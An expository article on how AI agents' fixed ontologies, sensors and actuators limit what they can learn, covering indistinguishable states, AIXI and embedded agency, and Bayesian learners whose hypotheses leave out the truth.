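# Representational limits of AI agents: fixed ontologies and designed sensors and actuators

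## What an agent's ontology and interface are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. It gets the information through sensors, such as a camera, a thermometer, a keyboard, or a network connection that delivers web pages. The information its sensors deliver at one moment is a percept, also called an observation or a reading. The agent acts through actuators, such as a motor, a heater switch, or a command that sends an email. A rule called the policy maps the percepts received so far to the next action.

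The definition is wide on purpose. artint.info's *Agents Situated in Environments*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts a thermostat as an agent and counts a whole society as one too. It also spells out what the definition excludes. An agent's action depends on its percepts and past experience, its prior knowledge, its goals and its abilities, and anything that affects none of these cannot affect what the agent does. (The picture puts the agent on one side and the world on the other, a simplification that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reject for real agents, which are parts of the world they act on.)

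A thermostat has one sensor, a thermometer, and one actuator, a switch, and its rule is to heat below 19 °C. With wheels, it could become a small household robot that drives from room to room, reads the temperature and switches heaters on and off. To get the bedroom warm by ten o'clock and keep the heating bill low, the robot would have to predict how fast the bedroom warms up. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do.

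*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that researchers do not agree on what a world model is or what it should predict. It proposes a narrow definition: a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing power. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, prefers a broad definition, covering any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with prediction or decisions. The thermostat works without a model of either kind, but *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of simple goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

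An agent's interface consists of its sensors, which determine the signals it can receive, and its actuators, which determine the actions it can take. Theorists usually hold the interface constant. In the standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process, the world has a hidden state. The agent receives an observation that depends on this state, then picks an action that affects how the state changes. It can base its choice only on its history of observations and actions. Zhu assumes fixed sets of observations and actions "for simplicity", but notes that one could add a variable for the agent's body and let both sets depend on it.

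An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of objects, properties and relations that its model can represent. The word comes from philosophy, where ontology is the study of what there is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, computer scientists are concerned with what a system assumes to exist in some domain for some computational purpose, and leave open whether it ultimately exists. The household robot's ontology might include rooms, doors and heaters, a temperature for each room, and the relation of one room being next to another. The robot's world model makes its predictions in those terms. Two robots with the same ontology can still make different predictions about how fast the bedroom cools.

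### Three kinds of change

When the robot drives into the bedroom and reads 15 °C, it learns a new fact, that the bedroom is cold. After a week of such readings, it may also learn a regularity, such as that the bedroom loses a degree an hour with the heater off. In both cases it is learning within an ontology. Knowledge engineers build their systems to keep the ontology separate from the facts. artint.info's *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing* distinguishes the terminology, which designers settle in advance and rarely change, from the facts, which come in while the system runs. An ontology of buildings, for example, defines the terms for describing buildings and does not include any particular building.

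A new term alone does not give an agent a new ontology. If the robot's software adds the term "cold room" for any room under 16 °C, it can still represent only what it could represent before.

Changing the ontology is a bigger step. Suppose the bedroom forecasts keep failing on windy days, and that readings by the bedroom door come out three degrees below readings by the wardrobe. A model that gives each room a single temperature has to treat the difference as noise. A model built on air currents, each with a direction, a speed and a temperature, can predict it. No definition made from rooms and room temperatures would yield a current, since two houses can match in every room's temperature and have quite different draughts. Yet the thermometer and the wheels are the same as before. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies changes of exactly this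 type: he treats the agent's sensor and motor signals as fixed and replaces the model behind them. (He writes "model, or ontology" as if the two were one thing. They are worth keeping apart, because more data can correct a model without altering its terms.)

Adding a humidity sensor, for example, changes the robot's interface and lets it respond to something that made no difference to it before. The readings are of little use until the robot's model can represent them, so a new sensor often requires a new ontology as well. An ontology can also include things the interface can't detect. The robot's software may well have a variable for "the bathroom air is damp" but no way to determine its value.

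### What no computation can recover

The robot in the bathroom has a thermometer but no humidity sensor. It can heat the room or drive out to the hall. Here are invented readings for three possible states of the bathroom.

| State of the bathroom | On arrival | After ten minutes of heating | After driving out to the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window shut, air dry | 18 °C | 21 °C | 17 °C |
| Window shut, air damp | 18 °C | 21 °C | 17 °C |
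| Window open, air dry | 18 °C | 19 °C | 17 °C |

With the window shut, dry air and damp air give the same reading in every column. Suppose this holds for any sequence of actions the robot takes. On arrival, its program receives 18 in both cases, so it picks the same action, which brings the same next reading, and so on. The two histories therefore stay identical for any number of steps. (If the program uses randomness, it produces the same outputs with the same probabilities.) A faster processor or a better algorithm does not help, because it would have the same numbers to work with.

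Probability theory gives the same answer. By Bayes' rule,

odds of damp after the readings = odds of damp before × P(readings | damp) / P(readings | dry)

and the fraction on the right is always exactly 1. A robot that starts out with a one-in-three chance of damp will still have one in three after a year of readings. Prior knowledge can make that figure a good one (bathrooms in winter often are damp), but the robot will apply it equally in the dry bathroom and the damp one.

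Weinstein and LaValle (2024), in *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots*, define two environments as indistinguishable if every control signal, however long, yields identical sensor readings in both. In one of their standard examples, a robot that senses only the stretch of corridor around it gets the same readings from a ring-shaped corridor as from an endless straight one, and may keep adding "new" corridor to its map forever. A single sensor similarly groups the states of the world by the reading they produce, and cannot distinguish states within a group. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) gives the example of a proximity sensor that registers only whether a wall is within five centimetres, so all positions inside that distance produce the same reading. Cariani (1998), a theorist of adaptive sensing, argued that if the designer of a machine classifier leaves out a feature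 that the task needs, computation on the remaining features cannot replace it.

How much this rules out in practice depends on the word "every". Damp air takes slightly more heat to warm than dry air, so a sensitive enough thermometer might detect the difference, and the readings of real sensors are often slightly affected by things they weren't meant to measure. If the owner can type "the bathroom is damp" into the robot's control panel, the keyboard is also one of its sensors, and the top two rows are no longer identical.

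### What acting and remembering can recover

The agent can find out whether the window is open, but not from the thermometer reading on arrival, which is 18 °C either way. After ten minutes of heating, the thermometer reads 21 °C if the window is shut and 19 °C if it is open. The heater is there to warm the room, but here it also helps the agent gather information. Some actions have only that second purpose. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a robot with a "checkmail" action that leaves the world unchanged and only produces an observation about whether there is mail. An agent's actuators therefore limit both what it can do and what it can find out.

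Memory can also help an agent tell states apart. Suppose the hall has three identical doors, and the robot's sensors deliver the same percept at each. *Perseus* (2011) uses the term perceptual aliasing for places that look alike to the sensors but require different actions. A robot that has counted doors since it left the end wall can tell which door it has reached. More generally, an agent usually keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. The belief sums up the whole history, so it can separate states that the latest reading does not, but it cannot separate states whose whole histories are the same.

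Weinstein and LaValle recount earlier work in which robots drop recognisable pebbles and so find out that they have come back to a place. This depends partly on clever behaviour, but the robot also needs something that releases a pebble and something that detects it. Without them, a robot in the ring-shaped corridor could not tell whether it had come back to the same place, whatever route it took.

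An agent can also lose a distinction that its sensors registered. World models compress their input, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action. If the robot's model averages all readings in a room, it no longer represents the cold patch by the door. Better training or a better ontology can fix that, as long as the information still reaches the agent, but to learn that the bathroom is damp, the robot needs a new sensor or a report from its owner.

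### Written and learned ontologies

Some ontologies are text files. Planning programs commonly use the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which a domain consists of a hierarchy of types (room, heater, window), predicates that can be true or false of objects of those types (this window is open), and actions with their preconditions and effects. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal as stated in those terms, and reports failure if there is none. It does not add new terms, such as "air current", so the ontology stays fixed until somebody edits the file. Kamale and Berenson (2026) note in *PDDL-ART* that hand-made descriptions need such edits whenever the task, the objects, the environment or the robot's abilities change.

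A person no longer has to write an agent's ontology. Kamale and Berenson had a vision-language model write the types, predicates and action rules from a single demonstration of a task, a short description and a library of action names, and then correct them when plans failed. On simulated household and engine-maintenance tasks, the method succeeded 93.3% of the time on average, against 78.3% for the best alternative. However, the model had no part in choosing the interface, because the library of action names was given to it.

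A neural network has no such file. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes input. As the weights change, the network develops features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something in the data. Researchers have to work out afterwards what those features are. The ontology may still change after training, even though the weights usually stay fixed.

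A language model's internal representations of words can change with the text it is given, even though its weights stay fixed. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of everyday words such as "apple", "sand" and "math". They had assigned each word a place on a grid and produced the sequence by a random walk, so that each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. When the model had seen little of this text, its representations of the words reflected their ordinary meanings. Once it had seen enough, they took on the layout of the grid, and its next-word predictions improved sharply. However, when the researchers shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the new order appeared in the representations, but the usual order from Monday to Sunday remained the dominant pattern.

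Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Learning without training*. They showed that when a transformer block, the unit stacked to build language models, processes a prompt together with its context, the result is mathematically equivalent to processing the prompt without the context but with slightly altered weights. So a network with frozen weights can act like different networks depending on its context. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026) found that open-weight models often encoded novel meanings from the context and then failed to use them in simple tasks. Even the best reasoning models of the time did not use them reliably.

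A planner's fixed ontology is a closed list that anyone can read. In a trained network, the ontology is fixed in the sense that the weights can produce only certain features across all possible inputs, a limit nobody can find by inspecting the weights.

### Frames

A frame is an agent's set of assumptions about what situation it is in and what is relevant there. For example, a robot gets a reading of 34 °C from the kitchen thermometer. If this is an ordinary evening, someone is using the oven and the robot can ignore the reading. If nobody is home, there may be a fire. If the robot is still at the factory, an engineer may be holding a heat lamp to the sensor. These three frames lead to very different actions, even though they use the same ontology (kitchens, ovens, fires, engineers) and the same thermometer.

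A frame, such as the assumption "this is a test", can often be stated as a fact within the ontology, and ordinary evidence can then correct it. Zhu's formalism allows for this, since nothing tells the agent which environment it is in and it has to infer that from its history. But a frame differs from other facts because it determines which of them the agent gives any weight, including those that would count against the frame. For example, a robot that assumes the heat it senses is a test will also discount the smoke.

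### Ten cases

AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is a way to study how far learning alone can go when the agent considers every computable world but its interface stays fixed. To study learning with too small a set of possible worlds, we can use a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses leave out the true one.

Four cases test how an agent's ontology can change while its interface stays the same. In de Blanc's example, a corridor turns out to be longer than the agent's model allowed, and the agent's goal must still apply after the model is corrected. The engine block and the coconut come from an argument that no algorithm can find truly new uses for things. A network trained on orbits is used to test whether a model that predicts well has also learned the concept of gravity. In the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, agents have to discover the objects and goals in each world.

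Robots that work out what their own sensors and motors do are a borderline case, because the hardware stays the same but the robot's model of it changes. The report discusses changes to the interface itself in devices that grew their own sensors and in language model agents, whose text, screens and tools people usually choose. The last case tests a change of frame, using models that had been told they were in a simulation but acted on the real internet.

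## AIXI: every computable world, seen through fixed channels

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown world and collects as much reward in it as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer can run it, but theorists still use it as a benchmark, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper limit of machine intelligence. Its interface never changes, but its ontology includes every world that a computer program could simulate, so its failures can't be due to a missing computable world.

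### The formula

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the world as two computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape. The world reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the cycle repeats. Each percept consists of an observation, o, and a number, r, which is the reward. Both computers also have a private work tape that the other cannot read. AIXI's action at step k is

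aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ

where ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

In ξ, each program q is a hypothesis about the world. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has observed so far, followed by the future under consideration. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. The weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1 in 2¹⁰ for a ten-bit program. Short programs therefore start with most of the weight, but every program has some.

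The first line uses these weights to choose an action. It takes the maximum over actions, which the agent controls, and a weighted average over percepts, which it does not. The two operations alternate up to the last step, m, because a later action can depend on the percepts that arrive before it.

Suppose a box has two buttons, and each press pays 0 or 1. The agent gets two presses, and there are only three programs.

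| Program | Length | Weight | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 2 bits | 4/16 | Left always pays, right never does |
| q₂ | 3 bits | 2/16 | Right always pays, left never does |
| q₃ | 4 bits | 1/16 | Left pays on the first press, only right pays after that |

If the agent presses left first, q₁ and q₃ predict a payment, which is worth 4 + 1 = 5 sixteenths. If the payment comes, q₁ and q₃ remain, and the better second press is left, which adds 4. If it does not come, only q₂ remains, and pressing right adds 2. Starting with left is therefore worth 11 sixteenths. If the agent presses right first, that press is worth 2. Pressing right again if it pays adds 2, and switching to left if it does not adds 4. The total is 8, so AIXI starts with left.

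Suppose AIXI presses left and gets a reward. That eliminates q₂, and q₁ now has four fifths of the remaining weight, so AIXI presses left again. This time it gets no reward, which leaves only q₃, so AIXI would press right if it had a third press.

### New physics, same ontology

When the box turned out to change its behaviour, q₃ was already on the list. AIXI's full list contains every program, including those that simulate classical physics and those that simulate quantum physics. Human physicists had to invent the concepts of quantum theory, whereas AIXI would only have to shift weight from the classical programs to the quantum ones.

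In an example with invented numbers, a quantum program is 200 bits longer than a classical one, so it starts with a tiny share of the weight. Then an experiment gives a reading that the classical program gets wrong, which rules that program out. A patched version that includes the anomaly as an exception survives, but each exception adds 20 bits. After ten anomalies, the patched program is as long as the quantum one. After an eleventh, the quantum program has about a million times its weight.

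Hutter also gives a bound on how much error this kind of learning involves, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proved for the prediction of binary sequences. Add up the expected squared errors of all predictions, for ever. The total is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true world, plus a constant. It is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The result assumes realizability, which for AIXI means that the true world is computable. (A learner whose hypotheses leave out the truth has no such guarantee.)

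AIXI's goal also remains well defined when the physics changes, because it is stated in terms of percepts. The reward is a number on the input tape, whatever the world is made of.

The weights depend on the choice of U, because a program's length depends on the programming language. This choice matters little for pure prediction in the long run, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI, which also acts, misbehave drastically. For example, the agent may give most of its weight to worlds in which any departure from its routine brings disaster. It then never departs from the routine, so it never gets the percepts that would correct its beliefs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call such beliefs dogmatic. So even an agent that considers every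 computable world depends on its designer's choice of language, because the language determines which worlds count as simple.

Some worlds also make it impossible for any learner to recover from a mistake. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action determines whether the agent receives reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever. The action that leads to reward 1 in one world leads to reward 0 in the other, so an agent that does well in one does as badly as possible in the other.

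### What the channels leave out

The designer also chooses the sets of possible percepts and actions. Hutter does not expect this choice to introduce bias if the sets are simple and large, such as all strings of 2¹⁶ symbols. One drawback he notes is that an agent learning noughts and crosses through a camera and a monitor must also learn to see and draw.

That is true of the format, but a long string doesn't help if nothing connects it to the fact in question. Even with unlimited computing power and programs that simulate damp air, AIXI in the household robot's body could not tell the damp bathroom from the dry one.

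AIXI can represent some changes to its own channels. A program can simulate a world in which the camera goes dark at step 1,000. It can also simulate one in which the agent buys a humidity meter and holds it up to the camera, which an AIXI with a camera and an arm could do. AIXI can represent any change that alters the sequence of symbols on its existing tapes. But every hypothesis is, by definition, a function from strings of existing actions to strings of existing percepts, so none describes a third tape or a symbol that the agent could not receive before. How much this matters depends on how rich the first interface was. It may matter very little for an agent with a camera and an arm, but an agent with only a thermometer would depend on somebody to encode other information as changes in temperature.

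### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, pointed out that AIXI cannot represent the possibility of an outside event changing its own computations. As a result, in the wording that *Anvil Problem* quotes, it will at some point "drop an anvil on [its] own head". He made the same criticism of AIXItl, Hutter's computable version, which considers only programs up to a length l that run for at most t steps per cycle.

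The cause is in the formula, which has a "max" at every future step, so every plan assumes that AIXI will keep working and pick the best action right up to the end. The programs supply only percepts, and no percept can remove a "max". The formula also assumes a perfect record of the past. *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXI could aim a sensor at its own memory cells and learn to predict the readings, yet still be certain that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories.

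In reply, Hutter has suggested that a person could train AIXI not to drop an anvil on itself by watching it and controlling its reward with a button. The person would lower the reward as soon as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, since punishment after it lands would come too late. AIXI would then learn that lifting anvils lowers its reward, but it would still have no hypothesis in which the anvil threatens its computation. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* reports a further reply from Hutter, that an agent will form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera. The same commenter notes that AIXI does consider histories that end, since some programs run forever without producing another percept.

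These replies cover more cases than the anvil image suggests. A program that simulates a room with a camera and an arm in it, and outputs the camera's picture, will predict that the picture stops when an anvil lands on the camera and that a crushed arm stops responding. If the reward stops too, AIXI has a reason to leave the anvil alone, provided it has seen enough other things get crushed. It cannot represent damage to its processor that leaves the camera and arm working but makes it choose worse actions. The closest hypothesis it can represent is a world that garbles its commands on their way to the arm, which might be enough to keep it away from anvils.

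It would help less with self-improvement. The formula already treats AIXI's future choices as the best possible, so repairing its processor can't improve them under any hypothesis. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code, but objects that the result is no longer AIXItl. One response in the paper is that it would still be AIXItl on the first step. But its first rewrite would probably be useless, because it starts without a good model of self-modification.

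Hutter himself describes a more ordinary version of the problem. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, before it has had time to learn about batteries. He concludes that a robot in the real world cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities to survive, like the reflexes of animals.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

AIXI is a dualistic agent, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Nothing in the game can act directly on his brain. Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, part of the world she is trying to change.

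"Embedded Agency" lists four complications for Emmy. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. She can reason about herself and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The paper stresses that these complications overlap. For example, a world much bigger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear whether an action belongs to one agent or several.

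AIXI is uncomputable, while all its hypotheses are computable. Computing its action exactly would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without doing so, and no program can work that out in general. So no program in AIXI's hypothesis class behaves exactly like AIXI, and neither does any part of a world that such a program simulates. If two AIXIs interacted, each would face a world outside its hypothesis class.

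### Can an agent contain itself?

It is tempting to draw a general lesson, that no agent can contain a full model of itself. The model would have to include a model of the model, and so on without end. For computable agents this argument fails, and one line of the programming language Python is enough to refute it:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

When it runs, the program prints exactly that line. A program that prints its own source code is called a quine. The first half stores a template with a gap, and the second half prints the template with a quoted copy of the template in the gap. The same text serves as both data and instructions, which avoids the endless series of models. In 1938, Stephen Kleene proved more generally that any program can be rewritten to obtain its own complete source code and compute with it. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to give an agent and its world access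 to each other's code.

Part of the claim still holds. Quining does not help AIXI, which is incomputable and so has no source code to print. For computable agents, the obstacle is usually time. AIXItl considers programs of up to l bits and allows each one t steps per cycle. Hutter shows that AIXItl itself can be a very short program, whose length grows only with the logarithm of these limits, so a copy of its own text would easily fit within l bits. But each cycle takes it on the order of t × 2^l steps, far more than t, so it could not run that copy in time.

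Size also limits what an agent can know about the rest of the world. Its source code can be short, but a memory full of unpredictable facts can't be compressed to make room for the facts outside it. So Emmy can know her own program exactly and still have only a rough picture of the street.

Self-knowledge creates another problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an agent that knows its own source code and can take either $5 or $10. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it can prove that this earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it earns $5, and if it takes the $10, it earns nothing". If this sentence had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition never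 happens. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

AIXI does not have this problem, because the formula treats its action as an input from outside the world, not as a fact to predict. The fixed channels that prevent AIXI from representing its own hardware also give the question "what if I did something else?" a clear meaning.

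### Repairs

Most of the repairs start with the case where two AIXIs meet. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to the world it is really in, including the other agents there. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of agents who consider that whole class. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategies does not work. Suppose the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's predictions, and so changes the second player's best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list.

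One solution is a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Such questions normally lead to paradox. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no", so either fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering "yes" at random half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

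*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) replaced AIXI's hypotheses with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The new hypotheses need not be computable, but an AIXI that uses them is itself a program of this kind. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and gave a complete solution. In a known, infinitely repeated game, their Bayesian players eventually play nearly the best replies to one another. If the game is unknown, they must sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it.

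The strategies in this solution are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely but can never tell how close it has come. The fixed channels survive untouched. A strategy is still a function from past actions and percepts to the next action, and nothing in the game can overwrite it. (An agent can also skip the model of the world and predict its future rewards directly, as in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), but the proof that it does well still needs a grain of truth.)

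Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tested a more direct repair, which drops the assumption that actions come from outside. Their "joint AIXI" uses one set of hypotheses to predict the whole alternating series of actions and percepts, so it must predict its own behaviour too. It can fail even in a very simple world that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, it never securely learns this rule. Those sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also proved that rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic world. The sets of actions and percepts available to joint AIXI also stay fixed throughout.

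Meulemans and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their agents have hypotheses about "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and an oracle-like construction ensures that the true universe is among them. An agent's own choice then becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two identical agents must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would gain by defecting whatever the other does. Under standard game theory, both should defect. But one of these agents can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its twin will cooperate too, and both do better. The same reasoning can make dogmatic beliefs worse, because an agent may treat breaking its routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

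This removes the separation between agent and world that Hutter created with private work tapes, but the channels stay fixed, because the universes still generate actions and percepts from finite sets that never change. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how such an agent could safely rewrite its own decision algorithm, and all their agents must share the same oracle.

The most extreme model, proposed by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in 2012, has no fixed channels. The agent is just a collection of bits on the world's tape, and the world can overwrite it like any other bits. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

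The repairs that keep the channels also have a practical weakness, because they secure the grain of truth with hypotheses that no computer can run. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any workable approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lose the grain of truth, and they do not know how much worse its predictions would then be.

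## A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses leave out the truth

An agent that runs on a real computer can use far fewer hypotheses than AIXI. The laws of its world may be short enough to store, but to apply Bayes' rule the agent must also compute the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. An agent smaller than its world usually cannot do this for the true laws. It can do it only for simplified versions, and probably none of those is exactly right.

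A learner's hypothesis class is the full set of possible worlds to which it gives any probability. Realizability is the assumption that the true world is in that set. If it holds, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives a strong guarantee, which *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* summarises. As long as the agent keeps to one policy, its predictions will eventually match the true probabilities, however little weight it gave the truth at the start. (Its beliefs about what would have happened under another policy can stay wrong.)

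Without realizability, the learner still has a weaker guarantee. *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of Demski and Garrabrant's work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the hypotheses to experts whom the learner trusts to different degrees. If each prediction is scored by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, an expert who starts with one eighth of the trust can beat the learner by at most three bits in total, however long the data run. The learner therefore does nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but this guarantee is of little use if that hypothesis is poor.

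### Two coins

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3, and starts with even odds. Each head is twice as likely under 2/3 as under 1/3, so it doubles the odds on 2/3. Each tail halves them. After any number of flips,

log₂(odds on 2/3) = heads − tails

In 100 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10. The learner then assigns odds of about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, to 1 in favor of one false hypothesis over the other. After 10,000 flips, the typical difference is 100 and the odds are about 10³⁰ to 1. The difference also keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the learner keeps swinging from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

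Before the first flip, this learner predicted heads with probability 1/2, the average of its two hypotheses. That was exactly right, and the data made its predictions worse. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) gives a similar example with bell curves in place of coins. If the hypotheses are closer to 1/2, the same thing happens more slowly. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, uses 0.45 and 0.55, and the odds between them take about 1,200 flips to become as lopsided as they typically are after 100 flips with 1/3 and 2/3. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved more generally that when two models are equally wrong, one of them ends up with a probability close to 1 given enough data, and which one is random.

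A second coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the learner considers only 0.5 and 0.9. Both miss by 0.2, but they do not fit equally well. The usual measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the true probability divided by the hypothesis's probability and averages it over what really happens. In natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat:

0.5: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082 nats

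0.9: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154 nats

The second figure is larger because tails come up three times as often as the 0.9 hypothesis predicts. On average, each flip moves the log-odds towards 0.5 by the difference between the two figures, about 0.07 nats. By chance, about one learner in five would still favour 0.9 after 100 flips, and about one in a hundred after 1,000. Eventually the learner settles on 0.5 permanently.

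### The closest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, a learner's beliefs end up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If there is only one such hypothesis, as with the second coin, the learner settles on it, but if there are several, it may never settle. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer hypothesis classes and worked out how fast beliefs concentrate. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual conditions for such results are not enough.

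These theorems mostly concern observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a sequence that does not fit this assumption, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. A learner that assumes the coin has a fixed bias, and considers every possible bias, ends each run giving a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just seen, which will not appear at all in the next run. It corrects itself slowly, and by the time it has done so, a longer run is about to start.

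Leaving out the truth can also be harmless. Step functions aren't smooth, but with enough small steps they can approximate a smooth curve as closely as one likes. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) uses this fact to prove that a learner whose hypotheses are all step functions still converges to a smooth truth.

Explanations that make the same predictions can also tie. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) considers a worker whose career has gone nowhere. Either she has no ability and her circumstances made no difference, or she has some ability and her circumstances cancelled it exactly. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the second needs two coincidences instead of one. Jin proved that a Bayesian with a smooth spread of hypotheses ends up believing the first, because more of the hypotheses close to it fit almost as well. The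 worker would become sure that she has no ability, even though the evidence fits both explanations equally well.

### Acting on the closest hypothesis

The closest hypothesis predicts best on average, but the measure of closeness does not depend on what the agent wants. Suppose a ticket costs 60p and pays £1 if the second coin lands heads, so that it is worth 70p on average. The learner that settled on 0.5 values the ticket at 50p and turns it down. A learner that put the chance of heads at 0.9 would predict less well, but it would buy the ticket and make money on average.

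The error can matter even more for rare events. In another example from *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises*, the data have a variance of 2, but every hypothesis has a variance of 1. The learner becomes certain of a bell curve with the right average but half the true variance. Under that curve, values beyond 3 in either direction would occur 0.27% of the time. They actually occur 2.3% of the time, so a flood wall designed from the learner's curve would be too low.

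An agent's actions also determine which data it sees. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analysed a learner with two hypotheses that uses Thompson sampling. Each round, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. One of their applications is a firm that sets prices while misjudging how strongly customers react to them.

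| Average daily sales | At £6 | At £4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong demand" predicts | 6 | 8 |
| "Weak demand" predicts | 2 | 4 |
| Shop A really sells | 3 | 7 |
| Shop B really sells | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Shop A's best price is £6 under the strong-demand hypothesis and £4 under the weak-demand one. When it charges £6, it sells 3 a day, which is closer to the weak-demand prediction, so it moves towards £4. At £4 it sells 7, which is closer to the strong-demand prediction, so it moves back. Dai and colleagues proved that such a learner never settles, however much data it collects. Shop A earns £28 a day at £4 and £18 at £6, so it keeps forgoing £10 on each day it charges £6.

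In shop B, each price produces sales that support the hypothesis that led the shop to choose it. The shop eventually settles on one price, and which one depends on early luck. If it settles on £4, it earns £22 a day when it could have earned £27, and its sales figures will never lead it to switch.

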